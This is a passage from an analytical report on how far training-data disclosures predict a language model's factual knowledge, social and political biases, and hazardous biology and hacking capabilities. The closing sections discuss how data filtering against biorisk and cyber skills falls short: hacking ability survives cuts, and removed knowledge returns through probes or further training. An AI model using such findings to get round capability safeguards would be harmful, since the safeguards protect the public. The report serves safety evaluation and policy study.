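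Models have a similar problem with names. Nishida and colleagues report that Pythia-12B, another model trained on the Pile, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test, changing the name changed whether the answer was right in 24 percent of cases. Different spellings caused fewer problems than abbreviations and aliases. When a question used the standard name, the total count across all names predicted whether the answer was right better than the count for that name alone, so documents that use other names seem to help.

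### Thresholds and synthetic rewrites

The log-linear forecast, in which every extra document helps a little, can fail when the documents make up too small a share of the training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 70 million weights on web text mixed with invented biographies. The model learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 25 percent of the text or less, but accuracy rose steadily once they exceeded 30 percent. At 20 percent, accuracy was still near zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

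The proposed explanation is limited capacity. A small model reduces its overall loss most by learning general patterns in web text, and memorizing biographies becomes a better use of its capacity only when they are a large enough share of the mixture. The threshold falls as models grow, so it matters less for large models. But it is a serious problem for forecasts from small experiments, because a small model may learn nothing from a dataset that a large model would learn a lot from.

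*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examined how models trained on ordinary text store relations such as the one between countries and their largest cities. In an OLMo model with seven billion weights, a simple internal rule for getting from subject to answer appeared reliably once a relation's subject-answer pairs occurred together about 1,000 times on average. The smaller OLMo model needed about 4,000. The link between how often pairs occur together and the quality of the rule looks weaker in Olmo 3. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.82 in the earlier paper, though the two papers measure the quality of the rule differently.

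Developers can also raise the effective count of a fact by rewriting the documents that contain it. Gu and colleagues got models to memorize many more biographies by adding compact rewritten versions. Discarding some of the biographies also helped, because the remaining ones then appeared more often. If a developer turned one encyclopedia article into fifty synthetic ones, a reader who counted only the original would badly underestimate the model's knowledge. The EU template has no field for how many times a developer rewrote each source.

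### Transfer between domains

Training on one kind of text can improve or harm performance on another, and intuition doesn't reliably predict which. Liu, Zheng and colleagues found that ordinary web pages had a stronger positive correlation with benchmark scores than Wikipedia, which most people would consider better text. In the comparison of 92 models described earlier, more code in the training data was associated with worse results on everyday language.

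In a mixing law, the constants $t_{ij}$ measure this transfer. If a developer disclosed that code made up 20 percent of the data, a reader would know $h_j$ but not $t_{ij}$, and would still need experiments to predict the effect on reasoning. Some constants might carry over from public corpora, but "code" can mean textbook exercises in one corpus and automatically generated files in another.

### Search and leaked test questions

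Corpus counts matter much less when a model can look things up. Kandpal and colleagues gave models three paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia along with each question, and accuracy improved for facts of every frequency, especially rare ones. Consistent with this, *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real names in documents with invented ones and asked an Olmo 3 model questions about the text. It found no clear relation between how common the original names were in the training data and how much accuracy fell. A forecast of the model's unaided memory may therefore be a poor guide to how a product with web search performs.

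Leaked test questions cause the opposite error. They inflate the benchmark score, so a forecast from document counts would be too low for the benchmark but might be about right for new questions. A search of the corpus for leaks has to include reworded versions of the questions too.

### The disclosure each forecast needs

| Forecast | What the reader needs | Lowest level of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
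| Which common facts an English-language model probably knows | Model size and counts from a public corpus | None of the training data |
| Which of two models knows more about a subject | The amount of text on that subject in each corpus | 3, if it breaks the data down by subject |
| Whether a model has seen an obscure fact | Documents that state it, under any name | 4 |
| Which mixture gives a lower loss | Proportions, and text for training small models | 3 if the sources are public, otherwise 4 |
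| Which of two filtered corpora makes a better model | Both corpora | 4 |
| How far rewriting raised a fact's count | The sources rewritten and the number of versions | 4, or an unusually detailed 3 |
| Whether test questions leaked | Searchable text | 4 |
| Which languages a model has seen, and which events are too recent | A language list and a cutoff date | 1 |

Coarse disclosure supports only the last forecast in the table, and a model's skill can vary widely among the languages disclosed. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that the median accuracy of 13 models on arithmetic was 87 percent with digits, 36 percent in English words, 18 percent in Spanish and 7 percent in Italian. A reader who knew only that a model was trained on all three languages could perhaps have guessed their order from each language's share of the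 web, but not the size of the gaps.

A cutoff date is more useful, although a model can still learn of later events from a search or from the user. The model probably also knows less about events shortly before the cutoff, because people keep writing about an event for years. If 100 training documents cover an event from the last month before the cutoff and 10,000 cover a similar event from two years earlier, the trend line for BLOOM predicts 35 percent accuracy on the recent event and 55 percent on the older one.

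## Predicting social and political bias from corpus statistics

Bias is harder to count than facts because few documents state a stereotype outright. Researchers therefore count how often certain words appear near each other. For common stereotypes, these counts are a fair guide to the direction of a pretrained model's bias but a poor guide to its strength. Post-training can also change the model's output enough to make the prediction wrong.

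### From word counts to a forecast

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how much more often two words appear together than they would if they were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(u,v)=\log_2\frac{M\,c(u,v)}{c(u)\,c(v)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of words in the corpus, $c(u)$ and $c(v)$ are how many times each word appears, and $c(u,v)$ is how many times $u$ appears with $v$ nearby. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines "nearby" as within 40 words on either side. It also adds one to each count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero when two words never appear near each other.

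One of their examples pairs the sentence "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" with the same sentence using "diligent" instead of "lazy". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus has one billion words and "Italy" appears 100,000 times.

| Word | Times in corpus | Times near "Italy" | Expected by chance | PMI with "Italy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lazy | 20,000 | 320 | 160 | 7.32 |
| diligent | 5,000 | 40 | 40 | 6.32 |

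For "lazy", the fraction is $320 \times 10^9 / (100{,}000 \times 20{,}000) = 160$, and its logarithm is 7.32. Unrelated words score about 6.32 rather than zero, because each occurrence of "Italy" has 80 neighbors and any of them could be the other word. The raw counts alone would be misleading, because "lazy" appears near "Italy" eight times as often as "diligent" does but is also four times as common everywhere else.

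The forecast is the difference between the two values:

$$\Delta = \text{PMI}(u, v_{\text{stereotyped}}) - \text{PMI}(u, v_{\text{anti-stereotyped}}) = 7.32 - 6.32 = 1$$

A positive $\Delta$ predicts that a model trained on this corpus will give the "lazy" sentence a higher probability, and a larger $\Delta$ makes the prediction more reliable. The formula does not predict how much higher the probability will be. PMI also doesn't account for meaning, so an article complaining that people unfairly call Italians lazy counts toward the stereotype.

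### What the bias tests measure

Researchers often check such forecasts with two sets of sentences, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. The English version of CrowS-Pairs that Yahia and colleagues used has 1,677 pairs covering race, gender, age, disability and other subjects. One pair is "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The part of StereoSet they used has 2,106 examples on race, profession, gender and religion, and each includes a third, nonsensical sentence to check that the model understands the language. On both tests, the bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, after adjusting for length, so 50 percent means no overall preference.

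The scores are cruder than they look. A tiny preference counts as much as a huge one. Some categories have very few pairs, such as physical appearance (72) and disability (65). Some items also mix stereotypes with facts. For example, a model may favor "The chess player was Asian" over the same sentence with "Hispanic" because India and China have produced many champions.

Even the neutral score of 50 percent on CrowS-Pairs is doubtful. An OLMo 2 model with random weights scored 46 percent overall and 21 percent on the pairs about religion. By the end of pretraining, its religion score had risen to 43 percent. That looks like a mild preference against stereotypes when compared with 50 percent, but compared with the starting score, it looks as if the model learned many stereotypes.

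Neither test asks the model to write anything. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues point out in *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024) that measures of a model's internal associations may not correlate strongly with its behavior on real tasks. The BBQ test has the model answer multiple-choice questions instead. When Yahia and colleagues used it, their smaller models tended to pick the same answer letter whatever the question, which made them look almost unbiased.

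### When corpus associations reach the model

Yahia and colleagues scored more than 780 checkpoints from several model families. For one OLMo 2 model and one Pythia model, each with about a billion weights, they also used a sample of the model's training corpus to compute $\Delta$ for every pair. They correlated $\Delta$ with each model's preferences, adjusting for word frequency and sentence length.

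There was no correlation at the start of training. From step 2,000 onward, it was positive and statistically significant on both tests and for both models, and in the finished base models it was positive for most types of bias. The paper shows the sizes of these correlations only in graphs. The figures it prints for the tests as a whole, 0.80 to 0.96, measure how closely the bias score rose with the model's language ability during training. Readers could easily mistake them for the accuracy of predictions from the corpus.

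The OLMo 2 model acquired most of its bias early, with its CrowS-Pairs score rising from 46 to 58 percent in the first 7 percent of pretraining. The score then changed very little, and was within 0.1 points of 59.7 percent at the end of pretraining, mid-training and post-training. Although the overall score barely changed during post-training, the score for nationality rose from 53 to 58 percent, and the score for sexual orientation fell from 48 to 41 percent, a change of seven pairs.

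To test whether post-training had changed the model's internal associations, the researchers added noise to the word naming the group, which weakened the model's preference. They then restored the model's internal state at a single location and measured how much of the preference came back. For gender in OLMo 2, restoring the first layer's state for that word recovered 70 percent in the pretrained model and 69 percent in the post-trained one. Copying the state from either model into the other worked about as well. The associations therefore seem to survive post-training largely intact, which fits Itzhak and colleagues' finding that cognitive biases come more from pretraining than from instruction tuning.

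This is good evidence that models learn stereotypes from words that appear together. It is weaker evidence that a developer's disclosure would help, because Yahia and colleagues didn't test whether counts from the Pile would predict OLMo 2's preferences as well as counts from OLMo 2's own corpus do. The Pile's counts might work as well, since large corpora have similar counts for facts.

### Differences that the data does not explain

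Models trained on the same corpus can also score differently. Yahia and colleagues tested ten 410-million-parameter Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds. Their scores for physical appearance ranged from 45.83 to 65.28 percent, a gap of 19.44 points, or 14 of the 72 pairs. Someone with the entire corpus could not have predicted whether a particular model would score above or below 50 percent.

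They also tested 25 of the DataDecide models, which have a billion weights and differ only in their training data. The table compares the standard deviations of the CrowS-Pairs scores, in percentage points.

| Type of bias | Pairs | Ten seeds, same data | 25 data recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 320 | 1.31 | 2.76 |
| Age | 91 | 3.85 | 5.24 |
| Race | 508 | 2.25 | 2.28 |
| Nationality | 216 | 2.48 | 2.37 |
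| Physical appearance | 72 | 5.91 | 3.93 |
| All pairs | 1,677 | 1.21 | 1.77 |

The comparison is rough because the two groups of models differ in size. Still, the choice of data clearly seems to matter for gender, where it doubled the spread. For race, nationality and physical appearance, changing the data produced no more variation than changing the seed, so even a perfect description of the data might not have helped predict bias.

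Mixing two corpora gave results that were hard to predict from either one. The table shows the bias scores, in percent, of models trained on different mixtures of DCLM-Baseline (a filtered web corpus) and Dolma 1.7 (which draws on a wider range of sources).

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.17 | 60.97 |
| 25% | 57.66 | 61.82 |
| 50% | 58.56 | 61.40 |
| 75% | 58.62 | 63.49 |
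| 100% | 59.15 | 61.92 |

On CrowS-Pairs the score rises steadily, as one would expect. On StereoSet the mixture with 75 percent DCLM-Baseline scores higher than either corpus alone.

The effect of quality filtering on bias was also hard to predict. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one web corpus and lowered it by 1.85 points for another, although StereoSet scores rose for both. If a developer had disclosed only the filter, readers could not have told whether it increased bias.

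Some of these surprises are probably noise, because the confidence intervals overlap and the researchers used only one seed for each recipe. But if seed noise is as large as the effect of the data, a forecast based on the data still fails.

Bias can be easier to predict when the corpora differ more. In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained several sizes of BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words. As the models grew, gender stereotyping increased in those trained on Wikipedia, and negative text about social groups increased in those trained on Common Crawl. These biases matched differences between the corpora, since Wikipedia had more male pronouns near occupations and Common Crawl had more negative language about the groups. In this case, knowing just the name of the source gave some indication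 of which bias to expect. After fine-tuning to detect toxic comments, however, the larger models were generally less biased regardless of which corpus they were first trained on.

### Political leanings

Political bias is harder to predict from corpus statistics because a political position can't be reduced to a pair of words. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used two language models to label large samples of documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

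| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3 mid-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia pretraining (the Pile) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| Olmo 3 preference pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of between 1.66 and 6.29. The true ratios may be higher, because the labeling models missed more left-leaning than right-leaning articles in a check against human labels.

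The researchers then measured stances on eight policy issues, such as migration, social welfare and environmental protection. If $S$ documents support a policy and $O$ oppose it, the stance of the data is

$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

so 70 documents in favor and 30 against would give 0.4. To measure the models' stances, they used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, for instance that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They put each statement to each model 2,160 times, with varied wording. Across the eight issues, the stances of the data and the model had an average correlation of 0.88. The figure was 0.96 for Olmo 3 after training on example answers, and 0.66 for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers and whose correlation was not statistically significant.

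A correlation of 0.88 sounds as if a reader could predict a model's politics from its data. To some extent that is true, but it doesn't follow that the data would help a reader tell two models apart. Eight issues are very few, and even for Falcon 2, whose correlation was 0.88, the confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. More importantly, the pretraining corpora take nearly the same stances as each other, with an average correlation of 0.96. If a model's stances correlate with its own corpus at $r_1$, and that corpus correlates with another at $r_2$, the model's correlation with the other corpus must lie between

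$$r_1r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

For the Olmo 3 base model, $r_1$ is 0.92. With $r_2 = 0.96$, the range is 0.77 to 0.99, so a reader who used the wrong corpus would still have made a good forecast.

Like the correlation between document counts and known facts, this one is calculated within a single model, across issues. It shows that Olmo 3's outputs favor environmental protection more than restrictive migration policy, and that the text in its training data does too. A second model could lean the same way on every issue, but half as strongly, and have exactly the same correlation.

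Only Pythia leaned slightly toward restrictive migration policy. The training data would not have predicted this difference, because the Pile's stance on migration points in the same direction as the other corpora's. Ceron and colleagues describe their result as an association and don't claim that changing the data would change a model's politics in proportion.

### Amplification and mismatched prompts

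Bias amplification is a model's tendency to exaggerate an imbalance in its training data. If a tenth of the engineers in a corpus are women, bias amplification would make fewer than a tenth of the engineers the model invents women, so the simplest forecast, that the model will match the corpus, would be too high.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied it in Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. They compared the share of women in generated images, $G$, with the share in the training images for the same occupation, $T$, and defined amplification as

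$$A = |G-50| - |T-50|$$

Women made up 25 percent of the engineers in the training images but only 10 percent of those in the generated images. The distance from an even split therefore grew from 25 to 40 percentage points, an amplification of 15 points. The average amplification over 62 occupations was 12.57 points.

Much of the measured amplification came from a mismatch between the training captions and the prompts. People often mention gender in a caption when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, 68 percent of captions for female mechanics did so, compared with 30 percent for male mechanics. The prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never mentioned gender. Among training images whose captions also omitted it, only 10 percent of the engineers were women, the same as in the generated images. Comparing the generated images only with training images whose captions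 lacked gender words and resembled the prompts reduced average amplification from 12.57 to 4.35 points.

A forecast of bias based on totals for the whole corpus can be wrong even when the totals are accurate. Counts from text that resembles what users will type would be more useful, but a developer would have to guess what that is. Seshadri and colleagues excluded occupations whose bias changed direction between training and generation, so their averages don't show how often a forecast would get the direction wrong.

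Thaler and colleagues tested whether a language model amplifies the gender bias in its training text. They counted gendered words near 220 occupations in samples from Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo model, and compared the counts with those from more than three million generated passages. In the corpus, only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The pretrained model followed the corpus closely but under-represented women even more.

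### After post-training

Post-training changed this result. The table shows Thaler and colleagues' measure, from 0 to 0.5, of how far the gender balance is from equal in the corpus and at three stages of the model.

| Occupations | Corpus | Pretrained | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Protective services | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
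| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The final model over-represents women in most occupations, and its average imbalance is as large as the corpus's imbalance toward men. Word counts from the example answers used in post-training would not have predicted this reversal, because those answers were still 61 percent male. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the preference data played a part. The rejected answers leaned male even more than the accepted ones did, and preference training pushes a model away from rejected answers. A forecaster would need separate counts for the accepted and rejected answers.

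Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a similar shift in Olmo 3. They asked the model for short stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying gender. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If half the pretrained model's characters had been female, about 76 percent would be female after reinforcement learning.

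The example answers contained only 7.7 percent more female words than male ones, a difference the researchers consider too small to explain the change. The same data associated most of the 15 occupations with men, so a forecast based on occupation counts would have gotten the direction wrong.

Both studies prompted the pretrained models differently from the later ones, because a pretrained model doesn't reliably follow instructions. Some of the first increase may come from this difference in prompts, as with the image captions. It can't explain the later increases in Olmo 3, because Gadhia and colleagues gave the same instructions at each later stage.

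In both studies, post-training made female characters more common overall, but they were still less common in occupations that people associate with men than in other occupations.

### Which forecasts hold

A reader with access to a corpus can usually predict the direction of a common association in the pretrained model, and can probably predict which occupations will have the fewest women in the model's output even after post-training. However, a reader without the disclosure could also predict that a model associates construction with men, using employment statistics or counts from another public corpus.

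The strength of a bias is much harder to predict, because it varies with the seed and the wording of the prompt. For small groups, even the direction is uncertain. When a group's name appears near a word only once in the corpus, a second appearance adds about 0.6 to the PMI, more than half the difference in the Italy example. The tests also have too few pairs about such groups to check a forecast.

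Forecasts of bias in open conversation are the least reliable, and they are the ones most users would care about. Coarse disclosure doesn't help with them because it includes no word counts. A developer could publish counts for a fixed list of occupations and groups without releasing any documents. The most informative version would also cover the post-training data, with separate counts for accepted and rejected answers.

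## Inferring hazardous capabilities from the subjects the data covers

Developers can disclose subjects more easily than word counts, and even a vague summary usually mentions scientific papers and source code. These subjects are too common in training data to show which large models could help someone misuse biology or break into a computer network. If the developer removed such material, that is better evidence about what the model can do, but mainly about whether it knows facts that a model can learn only from a small set of documents.

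### When the material is present

A training data summary that lists biology papers or code doesn't show how much the model learned from them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens and deliberately included many academic papers in the last stage. They tested it on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to biological threats but harmless in itself. The model answered 53 percent correctly, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

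Much of that score came from test-taking skill. Always picking the longest answer would score 46 percent, and three other language models all got nearly a third of the questions right from the answer choices alone. When O'Brien and colleagues dropped those questions, their model's score fell to 43 percent. They also point out that the test measures factual knowledge, while causing harm may require other abilities, such as interpreting images and using tools.

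Training on text about a subject can raise a model's test score even when the text is wrong. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to rewrite biology papers so that they were wrong, expecting that training on them would suppress real knowledge. Instead, this training often raised the scores of models that had been trained on little real material on the subject. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

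Developers don't always know which abilities their data will produce. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, noticed its Kimi K3.1 Pro model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during post-training. The company traced this to security content in its general mid-training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. A coarse disclosure would probably have listed the mid-training content as source code or technical text, like the code in any other model's data.

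### What filtering biology text removed

To test the inference from absence, O'Brien and colleagues retrained the same model on filtered data. Their stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 specialist terms. This removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36 percent in the last stage. A milder version used a second program in the last stage to check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. They repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models so that all the models trained on 550 billion tokens.

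| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Milder filter in the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology, choosing from a list | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| Threat-related biology, without seeing the list | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76.44% | 75.73% | 76.88% |
| LAMBADA (finishing a passage) | 47.08% | 47.29% | 54.05% |
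| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 55.75% | 55.90% | 55.78% |

On the version without a list, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer separately, and the filtered models did about as well as guessing. When the models could compare the answers, they scored 9 or 10 points above chance, perhaps because they could rule out some implausible answers. General ability hardly changed. The seven-point rise on LAMBADA is odd, but each column describes a single model, so the rise may be an accident of that training run.

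This is strong evidence that removing a subject from the training data can cause a model to lose knowledge of it. However, the models were small and had no instruction tuning, and a larger model might learn more from the documents the filter misses. In one check, the word list caught about 98 percent of the relevant documents. At that rate, if 10,000 documents stated a fact, about 180 would remain. On the trend line for BLOOM, the open model whose recall rose with document counts, accuracy would fall only from 55 to about 38 percent. That line comes from ordinary quiz questions and a much larger model, so it is a rough guide at best, but it suggests that widely repeated facts are hard to filter out.

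The share of documents removed is also a misleading measure of how much hazardous material the data contained. In the same check, only 44 percent of the documents that the word list flagged were relevant. When O'Brien and colleagues used the second program with a more lenient setting, they removed 0.94 percent of the main pretraining documents. A developer could therefore report removing a large share of documents, most of which were harmless biology.

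Filtering seems to work less well on tendencies than on facts. Two other teams removed toxic and other harmful text, and found that after safety training the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick with certain kinds of prompts. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, whereas a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without any precise knowledge. If they are right, a phrase like "filtered for harmful content" could describe either a filter that reliably removes knowledge or one that slightly weakens a model's resistance to misuse.

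### Two models with the same summary

The EU template would barely distinguish the filtered model from the unfiltered one. The table shows how a developer could fill it in for each.

| Field | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Size of text data | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | The same |
| Content and language | Mostly English web pages, with some academic papers and worked questions | The same |
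| Large public datasets | DCLM, with a link | The same |
| Other public datasets | A general description | The same |
| Scraped websites | None, since the web pages came from a public dataset | The same |
| Removal of illegal content | Any measures against illegal material | The same |
| Free-text note on how the developer chose parts of a dataset | Blank | Possibly a mention of the biology filter |

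The size range is the same because both models trained on 550 billion tokens. DCLM, a collection of web pages, supplied 525 billion tokens, about 95 percent of the unfiltered mix. The next largest dataset was peS2o, a collection of academic papers, with 11.45 billion tokens. That is below the template's 3 percent threshold, here 16.5 billion tokens, so a developer could leave peS2o unnamed. Yet peS2o made up 23 percent of the last training stage, and it is the first place a reader would look for advanced biology.

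The field on illegal content doesn't help either, because the papers were legal. Naming DCLM could even mislead a careful reader, who might follow the link, find documents in the public collection that the filtered model never saw, and conclude that both models had learned from them.

A developer could still use the free-text note to say that it had removed documents on hazardous biology, and many would probably want the credit. But that statement would be true whether the filter removed 0.94 percent of the documents or 8.42 percent. To forecast how the two resulting models would differ, a reader would need at least the subjects filtered, the amount removed and an estimate of the filter's errors. A developer could disclose all of this in a short paragraph without revealing the rest of the data mixture.

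### Information supplied by the user

A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing information if someone gives it the text. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they included the relevant abstract with each question, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Filtering had removed knowledge of particular facts but not the ability to read a scientific text.

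A model with web search might find and use a document that its developer removed from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues answer that the model would add little, because a person who can search for the document could also read it without the model. That seems right for a simple fact but less convincing for a difficult paper, because a model can explain a text that its user would not have understood.

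They also tested a post-training method that scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous subjects. It made models worse at answering questions even when the abstract was in the prompt, and it worked well combined with filtering. A description of the pretraining data would not mention this method, although it greatly affects the product's behavior. Post-training can therefore make a model safer than its corpus suggests, as well as more dangerous.

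### Exclusion lists in biological models

Some models learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text. A protein language model, for example, trains on proteins written as strings of letters and learns to fill in hidden letters. Developers of several such models have excluded viral sequences as a precaution. An exclusion list like this is unusually precise for a data disclosure because viruses are a biological category with fairly clear boundaries.

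In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of excluding viral proteins from training data. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on a full set of proteins and on versions with different groups of viral proteins removed. The broadest exclusion removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, while the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

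Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and had almost no effect on other proteins, so the exclusion lists correctly indicated where the models would be weaker. The gap on viral proteins also grew with model size. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the unfiltered model's rank correlation with laboratory results rose by 0.196 from the smallest size to the largest, compared with only 0.071 for the model trained without viral proteins. For other proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

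The same exclusion list should lead a reader to different forecasts for different models. On the mutation test, the filter had a statistically significant effect only on the two largest models, because the smaller ones had learned little about viral proteins even from the full data. A developer that tried the filter on a small model first could have concluded that it did nothing.

The losses were also uneven across viruses. Among families with enough test cases to compare, one accounted for about 77.5 percent of the total decline in predicting sequences in the largest model trained without viral proteins. On the mutation test, the average decline over 31 sets of measurements was 0.124. Six of those sets came from the same family, where the average decline was 0.342. The other 25 therefore declined by about 0.07 on average, and some families hardly changed.

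The unfiltered models predicted this family best. The better the unfiltered model was at a family, the more the filtered model tended to lose. Most of the decline in predicting sequences was among proteins from human-infecting viruses outside the researchers' list of particularly concerning pathogens. Someone who read only the exclusion list would have expected the filter to work about equally well on every family, and might have been falsely reassured about the ones that matter most. To do better, they would need the unfiltered model's results for each family, which a developer would have only if it had also trained that model.

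The way a tester asks for an answer also matters. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) introduced the BioRiskEval tests and applied them to Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) out of its training data. The model's own predictions about mutations in human viruses had an average correlation of only 0.034 with laboratory measurements, as a reader of the exclusion list would expect.

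But Wei and colleagues then fitted a simple formula to the model's internal state, using a sample of measurements. The formula's predictions were about as good as those of a model trained without the exclusion. Evo 2 had presumably learned patterns from other organisms that also apply to these viruses, even though its ordinary output did not show it. Excluding a subject from the training data therefore doesn't ensure that a model has learned nothing about it. The result doesn't mean that Evo 2 could design a dangerous virus, which is far harder than ranking mutations.

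Both teams also found that further training can restore much of what a developer removed, so a description of the original data is a poor guide to what a modified copy of an open model can do.

### Why hacking ability survived

In October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and planned to let anyone download its weights. The company told reporters it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). So it removed security-related data from the training corpus and from reinforcement learning, but kept general coding tasks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

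| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But without them the new model would have gained 57.2 points over its predecessor, and they reduced that gain by only about a sixth. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, though a reader who knew only that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material might well have predicted that it would be worse at hacking.

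Outside tests also show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a capable hacker despite the cuts. In an evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best US models completed 28.5. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the newer model matched one of Anthropic's strong models from June 2026 on three other simulated networks. Because the networks differ, the results don't measure exactly how much the newer model improved.

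Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, with substantially more computing power used for post-training. The two models therefore seem to share most of their pretraining, and a summary of that data would have led to the same forecast for both. The cuts also probably did not affect whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about security from its original corpus.

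A more general reason is that a model can learn a skill from many sources but often can learn a fact from only a few. If a developer removes every document that gives the date of a treaty, the model has to guess the date, however much it knows about other treaties. Finding a flaw in a program, by contrast, involves reading code closely, predicting what it will do with unexpected input, testing the prediction and trying again. Programmers do all of this when they fix ordinary bugs, so a model can practice it on harmless tasks. The data mixing laws are meant to measure this kind of transfer between domains.

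Suppose that a task has several steps and the model must get all of them right, so that its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step:

$$P(\text{success}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

If the removed data mattered for only one step, and made the model about 10 percent less likely to succeed at it, overall success would fall from 90.5 to about 81 percent. Moonshot measured the same drop, although the real tasks are surely more complicated. A factual question has only one step, and removing the relevant documents can reduce the model's chance of success to the level of guessing.

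The design of Moonshot's test probably also helped the model. Maier notes that the model received each program's source code and a short hint, which gave it much of the information it needed. The biology questions that came with an abstract were similar in this way, and filtering made little difference on them. A test of remembered facts about old software flaws might have shown a larger drop.

The contrast between biology and hacking is less clear than these two cases make it look. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 400 times as many weights as the models in the biology experiment and, unlike them, had extensive reinforcement learning. Moonshot may also have used a less strict filter. A filter can find virology documents fairly easily because their specialist terms rarely appear in other writing, whereas writing about security shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary programming. A filter strict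 enough to remove the hacking skill might also have had to remove a lot of useful code.

### What developers disclose about filtering

O'Brien and colleagues cite public documents in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta mention filtering harmful content out of pretraining data. At the time of the study, none of these developers had given precise details of what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they checked that the filter had worked. A reader can infer from such a statement that the developer was concerned about the subject, but not how much less the model knows about it.

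Moonshot published a comparison with and without the cuts, which Maier calls rare, but the reports of its announcement don't include how much data it removed. Developers of biological models have been more open about the data. Evo 2's developers named the category of viruses they excluded. Maiwald and colleagues cite a similar exclusion in the protein model ESM3-open, whose developers reported much worse predictions for viral proteins and little change for others.

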